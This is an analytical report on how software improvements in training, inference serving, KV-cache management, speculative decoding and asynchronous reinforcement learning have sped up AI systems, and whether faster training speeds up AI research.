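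That factor is a net figure, so it doesn't reflect a good deal of the systems work. The third record introduced Muon, an optimiser that helps the model learn more from each token but requires extra computation. Three records later, Jordan divided that computation among the eight GPUs and cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. This counts as a systems improvement of 16%, but much of it only recovered the time Muon had added.

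Brunborg's list of every record since January 2025 allows a rough estimate of the gross contribution. Training became 2.7 times as fast between the 180.8-second record of early 2025 and the 67.56-second record that preceded two large jumps in 2026. Judging by their descriptions, the records that only made the code faster gave a combined speedup of about 1.3 times. They include fused kernels, quicker exchange of gradients, 8-bit arithmetic and newer versions of PyTorch. Records that combined such changes with changes to the model or its training gave about 1.25 times, and records that changed only the model or its training gave about 1.65 times. METR likewise finds that kernels and optimisers became more important in the later records, after an early phase dominated by model design.

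The two jumps are harder to classify. The first, to 39.9 seconds, combined a new optimiser, a shallower model, a large table of word sequences, 8-bit arithmetic and a CUDA graph of the entire training step. For the second, Brunborg used the servers' idle CPUs to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, showing which tokens usually follow a given sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Since the model then needs much less training on the GPUs to reach the target, this is mainly a learning gain, although it depends on code that can build the table very quickly. The table also suits this particular target because it lowers the loss on any repeated passage, such as an advertisement or a quotation from *Moby-Dick*, which may do little for the model's other abilities.

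Systems software can probably do more elsewhere than the contest shows. The original 45-minute run already used FlashAttention, fused kernels and PyTorch's compiler, so the baseline included much of the earlier progress. The model also fits easily on one GPU, which avoids most of the memory and communication problems of large runs.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* tries to estimate the earlier gains from the cost of training GPT-2's largest version, which fell from roughly $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in a 2024 replication. Cheaper hardware explains about a factor of 10 and less arithmetic about a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better utilisation and similar improvements. The result depends heavily on an unpublished figure, the number of times OpenAI passed over its training data. The calculation assumes 10 passes, but with 20 the remaining factor would be less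 than 1, which would mean that software had got worse.

METR cites a very different estimate by Parker Whitfill, who puts the total speed-up since 2019 at 707-fold on fixed hardware. In both his estimate and the cost calculation, the arithmetic needed fell by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to 27- to 41-fold, which leaves about 17- to 26-fold for faster execution. Much of the disagreement probably comes from number formats. In each clock cycle, an H100 does 16 times as much 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix units as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Whitfill counts the move to 16 bits as a software gain, while the cost calculation counts the speed of the matrix units as part of the fall in hardware prices.

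## How has software changed the speed of generation and reinforcement learning?

The training runs described so far work on text that already exists, so each chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Generating text is slower, because a model has to finish one token before it can start the next. Most of a chip's arithmetic units then sit idle unless the software schedules other work on them. The problem affects training as well as everyday use, because reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating text.

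### Why generation waits for memory

A serving engine, the program that runs a model for its users, handles each request in two stages. Prefill processes the whole prompt in parallel and saves every token's keys and values in the KV cache. Decoding then produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters and the request's KV cache from memory for each new token.

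When a GPU handles a single request with 16-bit numbers, it reads 2 bytes and does 2 FLOP for each parameter, so decoding does about 1 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs about 295 FLOP per byte to reach its peak speed. Narrower formats help mainly by reducing the number of bytes to read. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model that requires reading about 21 gigabytes of parameters per token in FP4. A server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, so one user can get at most 3,047 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic units are.

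Serving many users together increases a chip's total output, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, each request of about 8,500 tokens adds 0.28 gigabytes of KV cache, and the rack reads 576 terabytes per second. A decoding step therefore takes at least 0.96 milliseconds with 200 requests in the batch and at least 1.25 milliseconds with 800. With the larger batch, each user waits 30% longer for a token, but the rack's total output triples.

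Once the rack is using all its arithmetic capacity, a larger batch slows each user's responses without raising total throughput. Epoch AI estimates that, including the work of prefill, the rack reaches this limit at about 870 simultaneous requests with prompts of 8,000 tokens, and at about 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens.

### Keeping the batch full

Early serving engines started a batch of requests together and waited for the longest answer to finish before starting the next batch. If one answer needed 1,000 tokens and the rest needed 100, the engine spent nine tenths of its steps on a single request. Continuous batching fixes this by updating the batch at every step, replacing finished requests with waiting ones.

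Memory also limits the batch, because every request needs room for its KV cache and the length of an answer isn't known in advance. A simple engine reserves one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest allowed answer. If it reserves room for 8,000 tokens and the answer ends after 1,000, seven eighths of the space is wasted. PagedAttention, the method underlying the open-source engine vLLM, divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the answer grows. A table records where each block is, much as an operating system tracks a program's memory, and only each request's last block can be partly empty. The space this saves goes to more requests, so each reading of the parameters produces more tokens.

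This work continues because model designs keep changing. vLLM (2026) notes that newer models combine full attention with layers that attend only to recent tokens or keep a compact summary of the text. These layers have different cache needs, so dividing the cache into equal blocks no longer suits the whole model.

### Reusing earlier prompts

An AI agent working on a programming task sends the model a request, runs a command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. Suppose a session has 20 requests and each adds the same amount of text. An engine that reprocesses the whole conversation each time processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 portions of text, although only 20 of them are new. With prefix reuse, the engine keeps the KV cache from the previous request and processes only the new text.

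Real sessions depend heavily on caching. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* reports that the median request in AgentX, a benchmark that replays 393 coding-agent sessions, has 142,016 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis says an engine can take over 95% of the input from the cache. At that rate, it has to process only about 7,000 input tokens for a median request.

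Saving this arithmetic takes a lot of memory. At Kimi K2.6's rate of about 33 kilobytes per token, the cache for one such request takes 4.6 gigabytes, and 108 of them take as much memory as the model's parameters. An engine that runs short of memory must either delete some caches and recompute them later, or move them to slower memory. vLLM manages a KV cache shared across machines and, where possible, keeps each session's data close to the chips that will need it. Even with good software, long texts slow generation. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests.

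### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding puts idle arithmetic units to use. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. The engine keeps the predictions before the first one that the main model rejects, and replaces that one with the main model's own token. If the first three of four predictions are right, one pass produces four tokens. The main model still determines every token, so the method does not lower the quality of the output.

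Epoch AI estimates that good implementations of speculative decoding triple decoding throughput for a given batch size. Total throughput rises only 1.6- to 2-fold, because speculation does not speed up prefill. The technique stops helping when the batch is so large that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, since wrong guesses then take computing time away from other requests.

*The economics of speculative decoding* (Finn, 2026) explains why speculative decoding helps less with newer model designs. In a dense model, checking an extra token takes almost no extra time because the chip has to read all the parameters anyway. In a mixture-of-experts model, an extra token may need experts that the chip would not otherwise have read. If a layer has 256 experts and each token uses 8 at random, four tokens need about 30 experts, so checking four tokens requires almost four times as much reading as checking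 one. A batch of 200 requests already uses nearly every expert, so extra tokens add little reading, but the batch also leaves fewer arithmetic units idle to check them. Compressed KV caches also leave less spare capacity for checking tokens, because they reduce memory traffic but require several times as much arithmetic for attention.

### Separating prompts from generation

Prefill is limited by arithmetic and decoding by memory traffic, so an engine can save time by running them together. Chunked prefill splits a new prompt into pieces and processes them during the decoding steps of other requests. Ideally, the combined work takes only as long as its total arithmetic or its total memory traffic, whichever is longer.

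Many large services instead run the two stages, prefill and decode, on separate chips. A long prompt then can't interrupt other users' answers, and engineers can choose the best batch size and parallelism for each stage. But the prefill chips have to send every KV cache over the network, and engineers have to decide how many chips each stage gets, which depends on the traffic. Agents that reuse 95% of their input need far fewer prefill chips than a service that summarises a new document for every user.

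These methods don't always work well together. In tests from February 2026, SemiAnalysis found that many of AMD's serving optimisations performed well alone, but that AMD's systems were no longer competitive with NVIDIA's when engineers combined separate prefill, expert parallelism across many chips and FP4. This matters because leading developers use several methods at once. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models and hardware, reports that labs and cloud providers run cache reuse, speculative decoding and separate prefill in production.

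### Gains on the same chips

MLPerf Inference, the counterpart of the MLPerf training benchmark, gives the clearest comparison over time. Between the 2024 and 2025 rounds, H100 throughput on Llama 2 70B rose by a factor of 1.5, and AIwire (2025) reports gains of 60% on some other tests for the same generation of chips. These gains are close to the 57% speedup in GPT-3 training on H100s during 2024. All of them come from hardware that had been on sale for some time, so they don't include the larger improvements that often follow a launch.

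Much larger speedups usually involve different hardware. In the same round, NVIDIA's GB200 rack had up to 30 times the throughput of an H200 server on Llama 3.1 405B. The rack has 72 chips and the server has 8, so the gain per chip was up to about 3.3-fold. That gain combined the effects of new chips, faster links, a narrower number format and new software.

*InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a benchmark that reruns its tests continually because serving software changes so often. SemiAnalysis now calls the benchmark InferenceX, and its newest part is AgentX. In AgentX's first months, developers used it to guide more than 70 improvements to vLLM and other open-source projects, and SemiAnalysis expects most of them to help with real traffic too. But the number of improvements is weak evidence of their combined effect, and SemiAnalysis is reporting on the success of its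 own benchmark.

InferenceX data also give some idea of how much room for improvement remains. Epoch AI fitted its model of inference to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that they achieved about 65% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure includes the effect of communication between chips, which the model does not count separately. Together with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, these losses reduce a GB200 rack's estimated throughput from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Perfect software could therefore increase throughput by at most 60% for this mix of requests. The delay matters more to a single user waiting for a response, because it limits generation to 200 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

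### Epoch AI's measure of inference capacity

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The method doesn't support attributing the difference, a factor of about 1.8, to better serving software.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines data on chip sales with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The index rates hardware by its memory and the links between its chips as well as by FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It is meant to capture differences between chips (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For example, it accounts for the fact that a rack of 72 closely linked GB200s can serve long requests much better than its FLOP/s alone would suggest.

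Epoch AI's summary doesn't estimate how much of the growth came from software. Measuring that would require running old and new code on the same chip, as MLPerf allows. Hardware could explain at least part of the gap. In its earlier essay, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory bandwidth for AI was growing 4.1-fold a year and its compute 3.4-fold, so capacity for memory-bound work was already growing faster than FLOP/s. Gains from serving engines would come on top of the 4.6-fold growth if the new index takes the software on each chip as given, but some are already included if it relies on speeds measured with current engines.

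### Rollout, scoring and update

In reinforcement learning, this serving problem also affects training, because each round begins with the model generating answers, called rollouts, which are then scored and used to update it. The model usually writes several answers to each of many prompts. The score, or reward, can be as simple as 1 if code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the group provides no training signal.

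Generating rollouts takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning training. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Alibaba's ROLL Flash system, puts the share at over 70%, and *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 50% to 80%. Reinforcement learning systems commonly use a serving engine such as vLLM for rollouts, so every improvement described above can also speed up training.

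Faster serving alone does not stop chips from sitting idle when rollouts differ in length. The longest rollout can be more than 20 times as long as the median, and a synchronous system waits for all of them before it updates the model. Suppose 64 chips each generate one rollout, and 63 finish in 2 minutes while the last takes 10. The chips are busy for 136 of 640 chip-minutes, or 21% of the time. Adding chips would not shorten the wait, because the slowest rollout still has to produce its tokens one after another.

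Using fewer chips would reduce the waste. If 8 chips each take a new rollout whenever they finish one, and the long rollout starts first, the same batch takes 18 minutes and the chips are busy 94% of the time. But the model then gets its update 8 minutes later, so in a synchronous system, keeping the chips busier this way slows learning.

### Asynchronous training

An asynchronous system avoids this choice by generating and training at the same time on separate chips. The trainer updates the model as soon as it has enough finished rollouts, while the other chips keep generating new ones. The system limits staleness, which is how many updates old a rollout may be.

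Lu and colleagues derive upper bounds on the time per batch for both designs. Let N be the number of rollouts in a batch, K the number of chips, g the average time to generate a rollout, t the time to train on one, L the longest generation time and a the staleness limit. If the trainer uses each rollout once, the bounds are:

synchronous: time ≤ (N/K) × (g + t) + L

asynchronous: time ≤ (N/K) × (g + t) + L/(a + 1)

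The second bound assumes the best division of chips between generation and training. In the example with 64 rollouts and 64 chips, g is 2.125 minutes and L is 10. If t is 1 minute, the synchronous bound is 13.1 minutes. A staleness limit of one update lowers it to 8.1 minutes and a limit of four to 5.1, but no limit can bring it below 3.1. This agrees with experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which a small limit was often enough for nearly the full speed-up.

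If the chips are split badly between training and generation, either the trainer runs out of rollouts or finished rollouts pile up and grow stale. With a limit of four, the formulas give about a fifth of the chips in this example to training. Real projects also give most of their chips to generation, as Reflection AI did for Beam. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 8 nodes for training and 20 for generation.

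### Correcting for stale rollouts

A stale rollout was written by an older version of the model. Training on it as if the current model had written it biases the update, and learning can become unstable or collapse. The usual correction weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token gets a weight of 1.5.

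Such weights can become extreme. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each token, the ratio for a whole answer of 1,000 tokens is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Algorithms therefore restrict the weights, and ROLL Flash offers several methods. Those based on PPO, a standard algorithm, stop learning from a token when its ratio moves too far in the direction of the update, for instance above 1.2 for a token that training is encouraging. Truncated importance sampling keeps learning from every token but caps the weight. TOPR applies the weights only to failed answers and counts successful ones in full. These restrictions all make training more stable but bring back a little bias, so the staleness limit is still necessary.

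Systems differ in how they handle rollouts that are unfinished when the model is updated. Some generate more rollouts than they need and throw away the slowest. According to Hu and colleagues, this removes the long chains of reasoning that are most important for training and distorts the comparison within each group of answers. Other systems pause a rollout at each update and continue it with the new parameters. The old KV cache no longer matches the model, so the chips have to process the whole text again, which takes a lot of computation at 64,000 tokens or more. The finished answer also contains text from several versions of the model.

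DORA, from the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the model running instead. Each rollout finishes under the version that started it, and new rollouts use the latest one. As old rollouts finish, a central program moves chips to newer versions. It can also move an unfinished rollout to another group of chips running the same version, sending the KV cache along so nothing needs recomputing. The system must collect any unfinished rollouts from the oldest permitted version before it can move on, so an extremely slow rollout can still cause a delay.

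### How large the speed-ups are

The published gains range from about 10% to more than fourfold, depending largely on what each system is compared with. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) shows this unusually clearly because it compares one system with three baselines. Its scheduler uses a small model to predict each answer's length, batches prompts with similar predicted lengths, and then mixes short and long batches to give the trainer a steady supply of answers.

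| System and test | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| ROLL Flash, reasoning tasks with Qwen3 8B models | Synchronous training with the same GPUs | Up to 2.24× |
| ROLL Flash, household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) | Synchronous training | 2.72× |
| ROLL Flash, software engineering tasks | Synchronous training | 1.81× |
| DORA, open benchmarks | Synchronous training | Up to 2.12× overall, 8.2× for rollouts |
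| Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline, scheduling alone | The same asynchronous system without it | 10.9% less time per iteration (1.12×) |
| Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline, whole system | verl, a popular open framework | Up to 62.5% less time per iteration (2.7×) |
| Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline, whole system | MindSpeed-RL, which alternates between rollouts and updates | Up to 76.8% less time per iteration (4.3×), up to 3.22× throughput |

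The new scheduling idea contributes 12%, and most of the 4.3-fold gain comes from the asynchronous design around it and from comparison with a slow baseline. A team that already has a good asynchronous system should expect a gain closer to 12%. Chikhi and colleagues ran these tests on Huawei's Ascend 910B3 chips, so the results may differ on NVIDIA hardware.

DORA speeds up rollouts more than whole training rounds because the other steps take as long as before. If rollouts take 60% of each round and become 8.2 times as fast, the whole round becomes 2.1 times as fast. In production, Meituan used DORA on thousands of accelerators to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with 560 billion parameters, and the rollout stage became up to 6.2 times as fast.

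Apple's 2025 report on its foundation models describes an asynchronous system that needed 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less compute time than a synchronous one. The 75% may already include the saving from using fewer devices. If "compute time" means device-hours, the asynchronous system did the same work with a quarter of the device-hours and finished 2.5 times as fast. If it means elapsed time, the system needed less than a sixth of the device-hours, and that 6.4-fold gain would be well above the other results.

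Most of these gains are systems improvements in the sense used here, because the chips generate and train on the same number of tokens in less time. Staleness can reduce the gain. If an asynchronous system doubles the number of updates per day but needs 10% more updates to reach the same quality, the net speed-up is about 1.8-fold. The extra updates count as a loss of compute efficiency, just as extra tokens do when training in FP8.

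### Longer reasoning and agents with tools

Synchronous training wastes the most time on long reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, a 64,000-token answer takes about 21 minutes, while a 3,200-token answer takes just over a minute. A team training synchronously can cap answer length to save time, but then the model can't finish the problems that need the most thought. With asynchronous training, a long answer occupies only its own place in a batch, so a developer can allow it without stopping the cluster.

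An agent that uses tools may also have to wait while a program compiles, a test suite runs or a website loads, and these waits are hard to predict. If an agent generates for 10 seconds and then waits 30 for a test, its place on the chip is in use only a quarter of the time. ROLL Flash handles each environment separately, so the chips can generate for other agents in the meantime. It can also start more environments than it needs, so that a slow or crashed one does not hold up a batch. Prefix reuse helps too, because without it the engine would have to process the whole session again after each tool result.

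A developer using older software could still have trained an agent synchronously on short tasks or paid for several times as many chips. The gains in the table suggest that asynchronous design cuts costs by a factor of roughly two or three, and prefix reuse can save much more in long sessions. At half the speed, Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning would have taken eight weeks or produced half as many rollouts, which a well-funded company could probably have accepted. At a tenth of the speed, it would have taken most of a year, and by then a new generation of models would have made the result much less useful.

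### Does faster infrastructure lead to better models?

The experiments mainly show that asynchronous systems reach the same quality sooner, not that they reach higher quality. Lu and colleagues found that the usual corrections let asynchronous training match the final performance of synchronous training. Hu and colleagues also reported equal convergence, and Chikhi and colleagues saw no visible harm as long as staleness stayed within its limit.

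A faster system produces a better model only if the developer uses the saved time for more rollouts, harder tasks or longer answers. The most direct test would compare models trained by two teams with the same chips, algorithm and number of days but different infrastructure. Production results are closer to real use but lack this control. LongCat-Flash-Thinking was competitive with the best open models, but its quality also depended on its data, pretraining and learning method, so it is impossible to tell from the finished model how much worse it would have been with a slower system.

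Chikhi and colleagues describe an internal project to train a model for telecommunications. The new system reportedly cut the training period from more than three months to two, a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which is much smaller than the best benchmark result. Whether the model was also better would depend on how the team used the time saved.

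## Does faster software mean faster AI research?

Training models twice as fast does not make a team's research twice as fast, because part of the work doesn't run on chips. The gain depends on how long each experiment takes, how many the compute budget allows, and how much labour each one takes to set up.

### Time, number and labour

Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours writing code and studying results for every 10 hours of training, and needs each result before planning the next experiment. One cycle takes 20 hours. Doubling the training speed cuts it to 15, so the cycle becomes 1.33 times as fast. Even instant training would only double the pace. If software makes training s times as fast, then:

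speed-up of the cycle = (training time + human time) / (training time/s + human time)

| Training time | Human time | Speed-up if training is twice as fast | Speed-up if training is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.05× | 1.1× |
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 1.33× | 2× |
| 100 hours | 10 hours | 1.83× | 11× |

The formula applies when each experiment depends on the one before. A researcher with several independent ideas can prepare one while another trains, so the number of experiments matters more than the wait for any one of them. A team with 1,000 GPUs can run 168 experiments a week if each needs 100 GPUs for 10 hours. If each experiment also needs 10 hours of human work, ten people working 40 hours a week can prepare only 40 experiments, and faster software would just leave more GPUs idle. A hundred people could prepare 400. The GPUs would then be the limit, and doubling their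 speed would raise the weekly total from 168 to 336.

Faster software, such as a better kernel, reduces both the wait for results and the chip-hours an experiment uses. Spreading the experiment over twice as many chips also shortens the wait, but it uses at least as many chip-hours, and usually more because of the added communication.

A team can also use the gain to run larger experiments, since small ones can mislead. Developers have made a similar choice with their final training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, even though chips and software became faster. If experiments have to grow along with final runs, faster software may only keep the number of experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. That uncertainty is one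 reason *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds only mixed evidence that compute would limit AI-driven acceleration.

### How developers divide their compute

Large developers spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs for their released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this split at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

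| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never release. Serving users is a separate expense, about $1.8 billion for OpenAI.

The OpenAI figures combine press reports with assumptions. Epoch AI started from reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It estimated that GPT-4.5, probably the largest final run of the period, cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, depending on cluster size, duration and chip prices.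 Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of R&D spending, so the general finding is fairly secure, although the 9.6% is imprecise. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and would be about 12% without them.

These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If OpenAI's final runs had a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 40% and everything else had 20%, final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

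The split between final runs and other R&D affects which software improvements help research most. If OpenAI had halved the cost of its final runs in 2024 and put the savings into its other R&D, the budget for that R&D would have grown by about 5%. Doubling the speed of the other R&D would have been worth an extra $4.5 billion. Improvements that engineers make for final runs may not carry over to small experiments with unusual designs. Experiments probably also have more room for improvement, given that NVIDIA's research jobs averaged 25% MFU.

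More recent figures are larger, but none separates experiments from final runs. Epoch AI lists $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference at Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI's R&D compute was on course to reach about $9 billion that year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's commitments for all compute in 2026 come to about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, but Sacra notes that it includes more than serving customers. Outsiders may not get better data soon, since many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

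### What researchers say about waiting for compute

Across the field, researchers worry more about people and data than about compute. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first. In the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Compute seems to affect how these researchers carry out a project more than whether they start it.

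The survey is weaker evidence about the leading AI companies, because two thirds of those who completed it worked at universities, it took place before ChatGPT came out, and the heaviest users of compute were significantly more worried about getting enough. In an earlier survey of experts, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% expected unlimited compute to at least double the rate of progress. Unlimited compute would end the waiting and also allow much larger models.

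Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine having 30 digital copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast, but no extra compute for experiments. Most said the main remaining limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said compute was already holding back experimentation, because there was a backlog of jobs to run.

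Their estimates also give a rough idea of how much faster training would help. One interviewee thought the extra labour would have made a past project 1.5 times as fast, which implies that about two thirds of the project's time went on work that labour could not shorten. If that work was mostly training, doubling the training speed would also make the project 1.5 times as fast. Another interviewee expected the extra labour to give a tenfold gain, which leaves only a tenth of the time for training, so doubling the training speed would make the project just 5% faster. Training's true share of the time may be higher in both cases, because the imaginary colleagues would also design better experiments and so need less training. These are five people's guesses about a strange scenario, but they suggest that the benefit of faster training varies widely between projects.

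Much of the variation comes from the size of the experiments. According to Forethought, coding time usually limits small experiments, while large ones need a lot of compute and have fewer bugs left because teams try the code at small scale first. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2.

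Nobody has yet measured well how far labour can substitute for experiment compute. One attempt was inconclusive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which suggests that companies could give teams random amounts of each. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also concludes that how much compute limits research is not publicly established. The trade-off may change as AI agents take over experiments, since *TasteVal* (2026) found that one such agent got more out of its experiments when it used more compute for reasoning.

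### Frameworks and the labour of trying an idea

Automatic differentiation saves researchers from deriving gradients by hand. A framework records the operations in the forward pass, then goes through them in reverse and applies the chain rule of calculus, using a stored rule for each operation. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 2 by a parameter of 3 to get 6, the right answer is 5, and the error is the square of the difference. The difference is 1, where the square has a slope of 2. The result rises by 2 for each unit added to the parameter, so the chain rule gives a gradient of 2 × 2 = 4.

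With a framework that computes gradients automatically, a researcher who changes the model has to rewrite only the forward pass. Without one, every change also requires new gradient formulas and code to compute them. Mistakes in this code are hard to notice because a model with slightly wrong gradients often still learns, but poorly. The researcher may then blame the idea instead of the code.

Evidence for the size of the saving is indirect. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their descriptions suggest that forming hypotheses is quick and that coding and debugging take much longer. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others. That researcher thought a tool able to do this kind of work would take over tasks that fill 60% of their time, while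 another expected it to save hours or days in a project of several months. The researchers already had automatic differentiation, so their answers describe the labour that remains, some of which tools such as FlexAttention should remove.

According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), LISP and Prolog were the favoured languages of AI until the mid-1990s. They suited programs that reason with logical rules but were cumbersome for neural networks, so most neural network researchers used low-level languages such as C++. Better tools came with Matlab in 1992 and Torch in 2002. In 2012, Krizhevsky still had to write his own GPU code, whereas researchers today can usually start from working code.

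### When good software favours familiar ideas

Shared software saves researchers the most work when their ideas resemble earlier ones. Barham and Isard (2019) argue in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that systems researchers were improving performance on old benchmarks while "gradually making it harder to explore innovative machine learning research ideas".

Their main example is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design. In an ordinary convolutional network, a unit produces one number for how strongly a feature, such as an edge, is present. A capsule produces a group of numbers that can also describe the feature's position and orientation, and it sends its output mainly to capsules in the next layer that agree with it. The aim was to recognise objects better from different angles. But the new operation had several more dimensions than a standard convolution, and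 no library had a fast kernel for it.

Barham and Isard found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but were hard to run efficiently on GPUs and TPUs. Compilers that could generate new kernels handled only small pieces of code. In a test with a conventional convolution, one result was still 8 times too slow after an hour of searching. The compiler Tensor Comprehensions did better on capsules and beat a hand-written GPU kernel after about 17 minutes, but a whole model needs many kernels. The easiest and fastest solution in TensorFlow and PyTorch was to assemble the capsule from existing operations. This moved about 100 times as much data as necessary, which could make a memory-bound operation about 100 times slower than an ideal kernel.

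The problem also affected programming languages. Barham and Isard wanted to refer to the dimensions of a table by name, such as "height" or "feature", instead of by position. Existing kernels required the dimensions to be in a fixed order, which made named dimensions hard to add. Kernel developers had little reason to support them, because no popular language used them.

Slow kernels can distort comparisons between ideas. Suppose a new design needs 30% fewer FLOP for the same quality but runs at 10% MFU, while the standard design runs at 40%. The new design takes 2.8 times as long to train, so it will look worse in any test that gives both designs the same number of hours. Comparing them at equal FLOP avoids that mistake, but each trial of the new design still takes longer, so the team will run fewer trials and may never find the settings that suit it.

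Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix multiplications in deep networks. The field widely accepted these networks only after researchers began to train them on GPUs, chips designed for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

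Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to prove a different machine would have changed the outcome. Neural networks also needed large collections of labelled data such as ImageNet, which did not exist in the 1980s. Capsule networks have not become mainstream even though software has improved, so slow kernels may not have held the field back much in that case.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial counterexample. They also fitted existing software badly, but developers built expert parallelism for them because the potential savings in arithmetic were so large. The ideas at greatest risk are probably those whose value would show only in large experiments, because few teams will pay for a large experiment without a good kernel, and few will write that kernel until a large experiment has shown that the idea works.

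Hardware is slower to adapt than software. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and noted that it pays off only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Chip makers therefore concentrate on operations that are already common. In 2020 she expected new chips or kernels to accommodate unstructured pruning, which removes individual parameters anywhere in a model, but the H100 still gains extra speed from pruning only when the zeros left behind follow a regular pattern.

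### What newer compilers have changed

Barham and Isard proposed that compilers should represent operations as general loops, with no fixed order for the data, and optimise them in stages. *Composable and Modular Code Generation in MLIR* (2022) describes a similar system in MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers. The system translates a program into machine code in many small steps. This preserves each operation's structure for longer, so the compiler can apply general rules for splitting and fusing operations and depends less on recognising familiar kernels. The paper's results were preliminary, and its introduction repeats that machine learning systems are "still stuck in a rut".

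Since then, Triton and torch.compile have made unusual operations easier to run efficiently, and automatic fusion should remove some of the needless copying that slowed capsule networks. The slowdown from leaving the standard kernels also seems to have shrunk. The Triton version of attention that Zadouri and colleagues tested was two to three times slower than their expert-written kernel, compared with an eightfold gap in Barham and Isard's test. An eightfold slowdown may end a project that could tolerate a twofold one in its early experiments. The two tests used different operations and chips, so the figures show only a rough trend.

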